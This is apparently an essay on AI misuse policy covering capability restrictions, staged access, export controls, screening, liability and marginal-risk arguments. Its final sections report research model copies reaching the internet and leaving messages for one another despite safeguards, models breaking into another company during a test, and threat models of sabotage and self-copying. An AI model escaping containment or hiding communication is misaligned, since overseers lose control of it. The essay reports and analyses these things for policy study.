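- **Response:** Afterwards, courts can punish the culprit, companies can compensate victims, and officials can change the rules. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho. Partly in response, the federal government's comment website added checks for bots.

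An early measure can also make a later one work better. If a developer logs its model's answers, the police may be able to use the logs to trace an attacker, even though logging does not itself stop the attack.

Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm late in the chain of events leading to it. Anderljung and Hazell think they do so with good reason, because investigators can then see what someone did with a model's answer. Restrictions on capabilities apply before anyone has that information, so they tend to be blunt.

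### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability if later measures are too weak, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can hinder misusers much more than everyone else. One of their examples is MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises poisonous molecules. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting. Running on a 2015 laptop, the program listed over 40,000 toxins within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Nobody can protect every public place from a new poison, so Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such programs only as an online service with a toxicity filter, and an approval process for scientists who need the blocked results.

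They reach nearly the opposite conclusion about spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to one victim. A model cannot reliably tell such messages from ordinary business mail, so it may be better to scan incoming mail for fraud, whether a person or a model wrote it.

They compare the two sides by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

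targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse / effect on a caught use)

If the product of the value ratio and the targetedness ratio is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a service has 10,000 honest users who each gain $10, and 10 misusers who each do $5,000 of damage. The value ratio is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. Closing the service would shut out both groups equally, so the targetedness ratio would be 1 and the product 0.5, which means closure would do more harm than good. A check that shuts out 60% of misusers and 3% of honest users has a targetedness ratio of 20. The product is then 10, because the check prevents $30,000 of damage and costs honest users $3,000.

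Real measures can be far less precise. An early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of about 3. If misusers who fail the check download an open-weight model instead, the check's effect on misuse shrinks towards zero, while honest users lose as much as before.

### Giving defenders a head start

Under staged access, a developer gives a model first to people it trusts and only later, if at all, to the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were meant to use the model to find flaws in their own systems before criminals had a comparable one.

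The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers have repaired both.

Staged access is well targeted because it favors users such as the security departments of large banks, where few criminals work. However, it also excludes defenders who are not on the list. In October, Anthropic expanded its application scheme for security professionals to three levels of access, so that a team can apply for the one that suits its work. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity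 threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest hacking abilities. A developer needs a capability evaluation to know when such a restriction is necessary.

Under the voluntary framework in the June executive order, developers can choose trusted partners together with US officials. The order also tells the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. Although the framework is voluntary, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

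### The queue of unrepaired flaws

A head start helps only if defenders use it to repair flaws. Anthropic reported that by late May Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software, and estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's tally for 22 May, when it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs, or 0.8% of all findings. Only 9.8% of findings had reached the software's maintainers.

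The low figure for May is unsurprising because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The later count is harder to excuse. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers were completing about 30 repairs a month, and at that pace fixing the severe findings alone would take about 17 years. However, many findings are unconfirmed, so 0.8% is not the share of real flaws fixed. The counts also exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners made to their own private software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" about the data, and he objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

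Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people to check findings, report them and write fixes. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. The company committed up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. More money for maintainers would probably prevent more attacks now than more scanning.

The June order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs are most urgent. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic has said it will take part. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

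Once users install the repair for a software flaw, attackers cannot exploit that flaw with any model, open or closed. Until then, a model can work backwards from the published repair to an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

### Identity checks, monitoring and reporting

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers do the same. A developer could compare new users with lists of known scammers and organisations under trade restrictions. Companies that rent out computing power could extend the checks many of them already make, which would also cover some people who run large open-weight models on rented chips.

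Identity checks make other safeguards more effective. An attacker who keeps getting banned can easily sign up again with a new email address, but getting a new passport each time is much harder. However, checks don't reveal what someone intends, and criminals can use stolen identities or front companies. Checks also reduce honest users' privacy and shut out people without the right documents. It makes sense to require less proof of identity from someone who wants help with a letter than from someone who wants a model to attack a network.

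Monitoring can reveal intent that an identity check would miss. For example, a customer who asks for 400 persuasive emails, each in the name of a different bank, should be investigated. The developer can restrict the account or share what it knows with others who can act. After the events of June, Anthropic voluntarily promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them. A legal duty to report would also cover less willing companies, but it would need a clear threshold, or developers would report thousands of innocent customers to protect themselves.

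Developers can also make a model's output traceable. A watermarked model, for instance, uses certain words slightly more often, in a pattern that software can detect if the text is long enough. Paraphrasing the text with another model may remove the watermark, so watermarks work best against people who don't try to remove them.

### Screening DNA orders

A biological weapon requires physical materials as well as knowledge. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous germs and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. These checks work the same way whether the plan came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Most customers never order anything close to a listed sequence, so the burden falls on a small group of researchers.

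A determined customer might split an order between several companies, find one that doesn't screen, or buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. The customer could also use AI to redesign a sequence so that it still works but no longer resembles anything in the database. Screening companies therefore need to know how well current models can do this. A more reliable version of the test that Anthropic planned to drop would be useful to many people besides the developer.

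Anderljung and Hazell likewise suggest that companies offering chemical synthesis should screen their orders and cooperate with the police. They think such measures probably matter more than restrictions on AI models. Governments already control many ingredients of chemical weapons under an international treaty.

### Punishment and liability

The June order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud and creates no new offence. Levi and colleagues take the order as a sign that the Department of Justice will probably bring such cases.

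Criminal law has an advantage over any filter because a court can consider what the accused intended. It can punish failed attempts, and it places almost no burden on honest users. But it deters only people who think they might be caught and care about it. An attacker in a country that won't extradite him has little to fear, and neither does a terrorist who expects to die. A successful attack on a simulated company network cost about $42 with K3.1 Pro, so criminals could also afford far more attempts than the police could investigate.

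Liability instead gives companies a financial reason to prevent misuse. Anderljung and Hazell point to an American law that limits cardholders' losses from credit card fraud to $50. The bank usually bears the rest, so it has a reason to invest in security. Suppose misuse of a model does $10 million of damage a year, and a better filter would halve that for $3 million. Installing the filter would save a developer $2 million if it had to pay for the damage, but would lose it $3 million if it didn't.

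The comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank knows which card a thief used, while a fraud victim may never find out which model wrote the message, or whether the fraudster needed one. No developer could pay for a pandemic, and once a disaster would bankrupt a developer, the prospect of a larger one does not make it more careful. A developer that pays for misuse but earns little extra from a virologist's legitimate work also has a reason to block all virology. Courts could reduce this problem by holding a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. To judge that, they would need to know what the company's tests had found before release and what its competitors did about similar results.

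Liability can also influence a developer before it publishes a model's weights, but afterwards the developer can do little to prevent further damage. It may be impossible to hold someone liable if they release weights anonymously or from abroad.

### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government's most forceful public step against misuse that year relied on trade law. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos or Fable. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It followed the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 and led Anthropic to cut off every user.

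The order's legal basis was new in two ways. If the order controlled the models themselves, it was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had said in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. A bill to give the department that power was still before Congress. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

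On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order's rule on Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). He withdrew the order without settling whether the department had the power to issue it.

The order was badly targeted as a measure against misuse. Its terms would have let a criminal in Ohio keep his access while cutting off a hospital in Toronto. In practice both lost access, which gives a targetedness ratio of about 1. The order also could not keep the reported ability from foreigners, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

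The best defence of the order is that officials had to act fast and had no suitable law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* grants that Commerce may have no alternative to such one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules. But it criticises the secrecy. The government did not publish the order or explain why it singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected a grudge. After the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), which gives little guidance to the next developer to have a jailbreak reported.

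### The dispute over AI and cryptography

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than in one program, so everyone who relies on the affected methods has to replace them with "post-quantum" ones, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

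AI companies had told the government first. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA cited private disclosures from these companies when it called for a faster change on 2 December. Here a capability evaluation worked as its supporters hope, because defenders learned of the ability before any known attacker had it.

The dispute is over whether the companies should keep looking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did. By 8 December the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the request came from elsewhere in the administration. The companies' statement mentions neither a request nor a pause.

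The case for pausing is that a mathematical method may be short enough to steal in a single file, and nobody can take it back afterwards. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China would steal one, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. The companies reply that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Without the research, defenders would also have had less reason to hurry.

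Companies must also decide how much to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Mythos Preview helped find attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought this was the best time for AI to get good at finding such attacks, because the world was already choosing new algorithms. The December findings concern cryptography that people use every day, and the companies withheld their methods.

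That difference in treatment is sensible, but secrecy also creates problems. Outside experts cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and Caputo and colleagues describe a week when even cybersecurity specialists struggled to judge the threat while Bitcoin plunged. Both companies are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards may hinder academic cryptographers, who establish that a method is safe by trying to break it.

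VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, federal control over releases is stricter than June's voluntary order suggests. Classified reviews can keep dangerous details from attackers, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally.

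### How the measures combine

Suppose a gang that wants to extort money from a hospital has to find a flaw, get into the network, lock the files and collect the ransom. Its chances at the four steps are 80%, 50%, 50% and 20%. If the steps are independent, its overall chance is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

Faster patching halves the first chance and stricter checks on payments halve the last:

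0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

Two measures that each work half the time together cut the danger to a quarter. No single measure has to be very good, which is the main argument for spreading the effort along the chain.

The multiplication can mislead if one model helps at every step. A model that doubles the chance of success at each of four steps multiplies the total by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, so a test of one step will badly understate its effect. Safeguards may also stop the same people. If an identity check and a filter both stop the same half of attackers, because the other half have an open-weight model, the total falls only by half. But a developer that cuts an attacker off from a hosted model may weaken the attacker at every step, provided the attacker has no substitute.

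Model tests can help show which case applies. Mythos Preview sometimes completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network without help, so the separate obstacles to attacking weakly defended networks have partly merged into one. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 practical skill was still a separate obstacle to making a biological weapon. Physical materials are another, which makes DNA screening more valuable. A regulator would need to repeat such trials with newer models to know whether practical skill is still an obstacle.

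| Measure | Who bears the duty | Cost to legitimate users | Against open-weight models | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Developer | High for defenders left off the list | Gives warning before open models catch up | Thousands of suspected flaws found, few known repairs |
| Identity checks | Developer or cloud company | Some privacy; excludes people without documents | Only where the user rents computing power | Effect on misuse unclear |
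| Monitoring and reporting | Developer or host | Loss of privacy, false suspicion | No, if the user runs the model himself | Hard to judge from outside |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Low for most customers | Yes | Hard to measure, because attempts are rare |
| Faster patching | Software makers and users | Low, but heavy work for maintainers | Yes | 202 repairs of open-source findings in five months |
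| Criminal enforcement | Police and prosecutors | Very low | Yes, if police can identify and reach the culprit | Deterrent effect on AI-enabled crime unknown |
| Developer liability | Developer | May lead to excessive blocking | Mainly before publication | By analogy with credit card fraud |
| Export controls on access | Developer | Very high in June 2026 | No, once the weights are public | Led to a stronger filter; effect on attackers unknown |

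## Why put misuse at the centre of AI law?

People who want AI law built around misuse argue that misuse already has victims and that the worst cases could kill many people. They add that the victims usually have no contract with an AI company, that the company may know things nobody else does, and that politicians who disagree about most AI policy accept a duty to prevent misuse. The case is strong for a few extreme harms, but most recorded misuse is theft, fraud, propaganda and spying, and much of it probably does far too little damage for American laws on frontier AI to apply.

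### What has already happened

The clearest recent examples come from hacking. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, free software that connects a language model to hacking tools and can run an attack from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. According to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers had used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, governments and technology companies. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another operation, against customers of a backup service, led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts.

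The FBI attributes these attacks to a specific AI tool, ARTEX, which is better evidence of AI misuse than a general rise in hacking. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in the traffic it sends. AI agents also tend to be recognisable by how fast they alter a failed request or try a newly discovered password.

On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the term a Trump executive order tells agencies to use for AI. The FBI did not name the American agencies targeted or announce any suspects or arrests. CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving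 automated AI tools.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without permission. The attacks used familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But an AI agent could now find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

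Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both findings could be correct, because attackers can do a great deal of damage with old flaws before they start using new ones.

The Japanese figures are more dramatic, but the role of AI is less certain. Companies reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day. They reported 303 in all of September, or about 10 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). *Double Trouble* reports a belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but gives no share, and Xinhua does not mention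 AI. The figures count reports rather than attacks, so one break-in at a cloud provider can add many cases, but they also leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

AI developers also publish evidence from their own users' accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons development and fraud. One group built fake dating apps to defraud people, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. According to *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions cases tied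 to China, Russia and Yemen.

These reports can prove that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and cautions that they are not typical. It also judged for itself how much its models had helped.

Only one of Anthropic's cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may explain this, but those models were also available for only part of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Either way, there was a good deal of misuse of the company's other models, so a law that covered only the strongest models would have missed nearly all of these cases.

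### What is documented about biological misuse

Anthropic's report lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted and covers it in about ten pages, compared with 37 on hacking. The report is evidence that people have tried to misuse Claude in biology, but it does not establish that any of them could have made a weapon.

The argument about mass casualties therefore depends more on what models can do than on what criminals have done. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. The top models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests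 that a would-be attacker using a high-scoring model may still be far from making a weapon.

Supporters reply that waiting for a clear record of this kind of harm would be a mistake. Banks can learn from many small frauds, but the first successful biological attack could be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. Senator Ted Cruz's focus on biological and nuclear threats fits this reasoning.

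Some developers of open models also put misuse first. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) names dual-use capability and unmonitored misuse as the major concerns. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.ai, and Z.ai has a commercial reason to play down the danger.

### Victims outside the contract, and what developers know

A customer who finds a chatbot unreliable can cancel the subscription, but the South Koreans whose data attackers stole using ARTEX had not agreed to its use and could not demand better safeguards from whoever supplied the model behind it. Economists call this kind of harm, which falls on people outside the transaction, an externality, and it is a standard reason for regulating pollution.

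The argument applies to accidents as well as misuse, because both can hurt bystanders. It also explains why competition between AI companies won't solve the problem. Customers choose models that are cheap and helpful, and few will pay more to protect a stranger's hospital.

Developers also have information that victims and the police lack. A bank can see that someone broke in, but not the conversation with an AI model in which the thief planned it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed some of their thinking about operational security. Without a legal duty to report, the developer decides who is told what it finds. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", by its own judgement.

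The public also cannot assume that every company looks for dangerous abilities. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

A single developer may still see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and the people behind it may use different models at different stages. A reporting duty would therefore work best if one agency received the reports and looked for connections between them.

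### Agreement across party lines

People have proposed aiming AI law at misuse since at least the start of the current debate. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) told the Biden White House that frontier models were likely to threaten national security in three areas: dangerous science, hacking, and deception or persuasion. It called for a dedicated regulator and identity checks on customers who used large amounts of computing power.

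The Trump administration rejected much of Biden's approach but kept the concern about misuse. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but the introduction also states: "We must prevent our advanced technologies from being misused or stolen by malicious actors". By then, the British and American governments had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and CAISI respectively. Both institutes continued to test for misuse.

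Supporters can reasonably conclude that a misuse law is more likely to pass, and to survive a change of government, than one based on a more disputed harm. But politicians might agree on misuse because the duties involved are mild. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the minimum common denominator among those affected. Agreement helps legislators judge what can pass, but it does not establish that misuse is the most important problem.

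### How far American laws already centre on misuse

American frontier bills define the disasters that developers must try to prevent. Every bill CSIS compared includes CBRN weapons, as well as serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out with limited human control. Most later bills added loss of control.

| Bill | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold | Includes loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
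| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | No |
| California SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | Yes, added by a final amendment |
| Illinois SB 315 | 50 | $1 billion | Yes |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (not passed) | 100 | $1 billion | No |

Helping someone make a biological weapon is plainly misuse. The wording on crime and cyberattack is only partly about misuse. It can cover a gang that orders an agent to attack a hospital and leaves it to run unsupervised, but it can also cover an agent that attacks without being told to. An attack that a person directs throughout may not be covered.

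The thresholds exclude far more than the wording does. The attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the data of about 67,000 people. To reach $1 billion, the average loss would have to be

$1,000,000,000 / 67,000 ≈ $14,900 per person.

Few data thefts cost their victims nearly that much. The laws therefore focus on catastrophe, much of which would involve misuse, and leave everyday AI-enabled crime to ordinary criminal law. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a single death counts as a serious incident.

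Most attacks like the autumn's hacking would not meet this definition, which is a problem for supporters who cite that hacking as a reason for frontier laws. The developer of ARTEX also published software that controls a language model, which is different from developing a frontier model. The developer removed the original from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version kept circulating. To deal with this sort of misuse, a legislature would need rules for tools and their sellers as well as for models.

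Lowering the threshold to, say, $10 million would cover more real victims, but it would also require developers to assess many ordinary frauds, which their tests predict poorly. It makes more sense to keep a high threshold for expensive testing and set a lower one for reporting, because a developer that has already discovered a $10 million fraud can report it with little extra work.

### Does AI add enough to the danger?

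The most serious objection is that criminals could do much of this already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that a claim about misuse should establish the marginal risk of open models over closed models and older technology. They set out six steps, and apply them to the automated search for software flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** Hackers, small groups or governments might use models to find flaws in software.
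2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies use several layers of protection, search their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models.
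5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders could use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Using these steps, they concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk here, but considerable risk of sexual images made without consent. People could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and good defences were hard to find. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not completed all the steps.

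Evidence from developers and security agencies gives the objection some support. In 2025 OpenAI found that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities from its models. The NCSC found something similar about the attacks of autumn 2026. If basic security would stop nearly all of those attacks, a government might prevent more harm by helping hospitals fix their networks than by regulating developers.

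A familiar method can do much more harm when it takes less labour. Suppose a gang has the staff to attack 10 companies a month and succeeds against 5% of them, or one company every two months. With an AI agent, it attacks 200 companies a month at the same success rate and breaks into 10. The number of victims rises twentyfold, even though the method and the companies' defences are unchanged. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts this pattern, with AI highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals.

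The assumptions in the sixth step are also out of date. The NCSC's David Chismon now expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. On 1 December his agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change as models improved, so their method can still be used even if their 2024 conclusion no longer holds.

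A second difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on biology, open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, so on that test releasing gpt-oss-120b added little. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by less than 5 percentage points over the best model already available. Ten successive releases that each add 3 points would all pass, and together they would add 30. To catch this cumulative increase, a regulator also needs a fixed baseline, like Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2023.

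A developer can truthfully argue that a criminal would have used a rival's model instead. If every developer can use that excuse, none has to improve its safeguards. A legislature can require every developer in its market to improve them at the same time.

Marginal risk is therefore a good way to judge which misuse rules are worth having, though it is a poor reason to reject them all. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risk or account for unforeseen dangers.

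### Does preventing misuse mean watching users?

To find misuse, a developer has to examine what people type. OpenAI could describe an influence operation's work reports only because it had access to them. Other users tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A law that fined developers for every case they missed would encourage them to keep more of these conversations. A government could then widen the definition of misuse to include protest. The cases of spying on dissidents that Anthropic has reported show that some governments would want such records.

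Open models are useful for confidential work. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. But a gang can do the same, and no outside company would see what it was using the model for.

Many measures against misuse, such as capability tests, DNA screening and software repairs, don't require anyone to read private conversations. Where monitoring is necessary, a law could require automatic screening first, let staff read a conversation only after a serious warning, limit how long companies keep it, and make police get a court order before seeing more. Developers already monitor users under rules they write themselves, so a well-drafted law could leave people with more privacy than they have now.

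This reply works for a narrow law but not for a general duty to detect fraud, because a fraudster can spread innocent-looking requests over several companies, which would then have to pool information about their customers to detect the fraud. The privacy objection is therefore a strong reason to reserve compulsory monitoring for the most serious kinds of misuse.

### Does it favour large, closed developers?

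According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), reliable defences for open-weight models are less well studied than safeguards for closed ones. A law that required account checks, filters and monitoring could therefore ban open models in practice and leave the market to a few companies.

Those companies alone would then decide what AI may be used for. Many businesses would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of them at once. Open models also let people adapt AI to languages that large developers neglect.

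Compliance costs could add to the imbalance. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in early 2024. If outside evaluation cost $2 million a year, it would add a third to the first-year cost of a project that size. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it would cost 0.02% of revenue.

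Supporters answer that the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act already spare small firms the main duties. The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP also means the laws mainly burden the largest companies. In May 2026, public estimates from Epoch AI put only three models above that threshold, all from xAI or OpenAI, according to CSIS.

The exemption does not help a large company that wants to publish its weights. Such a company can still test its model, remove dangerous training data and delay publication, as Chinese developers have done. Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers respond to warning signs at a lower level of capability than closed developers do, because they cannot repair or withdraw a model after release. That is sensible, but it makes open release harder, and even a rule worded the same for everyone can burden open developers more.

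Open models were doing well commercially before most of these laws took effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 they accounted for about a third of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That figure covers only one service and doesn't show how open models would fare under stricter law. Protecting open models also wouldn't be enough to make the industry competitive, since Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they reduce concentration among the suppliers of chips and computing power.

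The extra burden is easiest to defend when a company is about to publish a model with a new ability to cause mass casualties. It is hard to defend when the main danger is that the model writes persuasive emails, because fraudsters already have many such emails and small businesses would lose a cheap tool.

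## What would a law centred on misuse leave out?

A law built around misuse would leave out most harm that nobody intends. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test, although no criminal had asked them to. An employer can also discriminate by using a hiring program it believes is fair. Some critics would therefore centre the law on loss of control, and others on everyday harm to workers, consumers and children. People also disagree about whether the law should apply to the model, the company or the use. Supporters of a misuse law have an answer to each of these critics, but it is weaker on loss of control than on most social harm.

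### Danger before release

Most testing rules take effect when a company is about to release a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this timing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful model can hurt outsiders before its release. Someone may steal its weights, or employees may misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and this could start during training.

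METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. If a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore wants developers to secure their computers before training a stronger model, and to test the model for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. METR also wants better protection for whistleblowers and more public information about unreleased models.

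Supporters of a misuse law can accept much of this. A spy who steals weights and an employee who uses a model to rig a market are both misusers, so the law could cover them if its duties began earlier. METR concedes that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by a hosted model's customers. Only the model's own unintended goals fall outside misuse, and there was little evidence of serious harm from them when METR published its argument in January 2025.

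The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants governments to intervene even earlier. Its *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand safety guarantees before work on them begins. One reason is that future models may keep learning after release, so test results could soon be out of date. But nobody can test a model before training it, so a regulator would have to rely on forecasts of its abilities.

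### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of these models found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled an outage caused by the copies in early July did not know about the messages. They repaired the system and restarted the company's hacking tests, and within days the copies were exchanging messages again.

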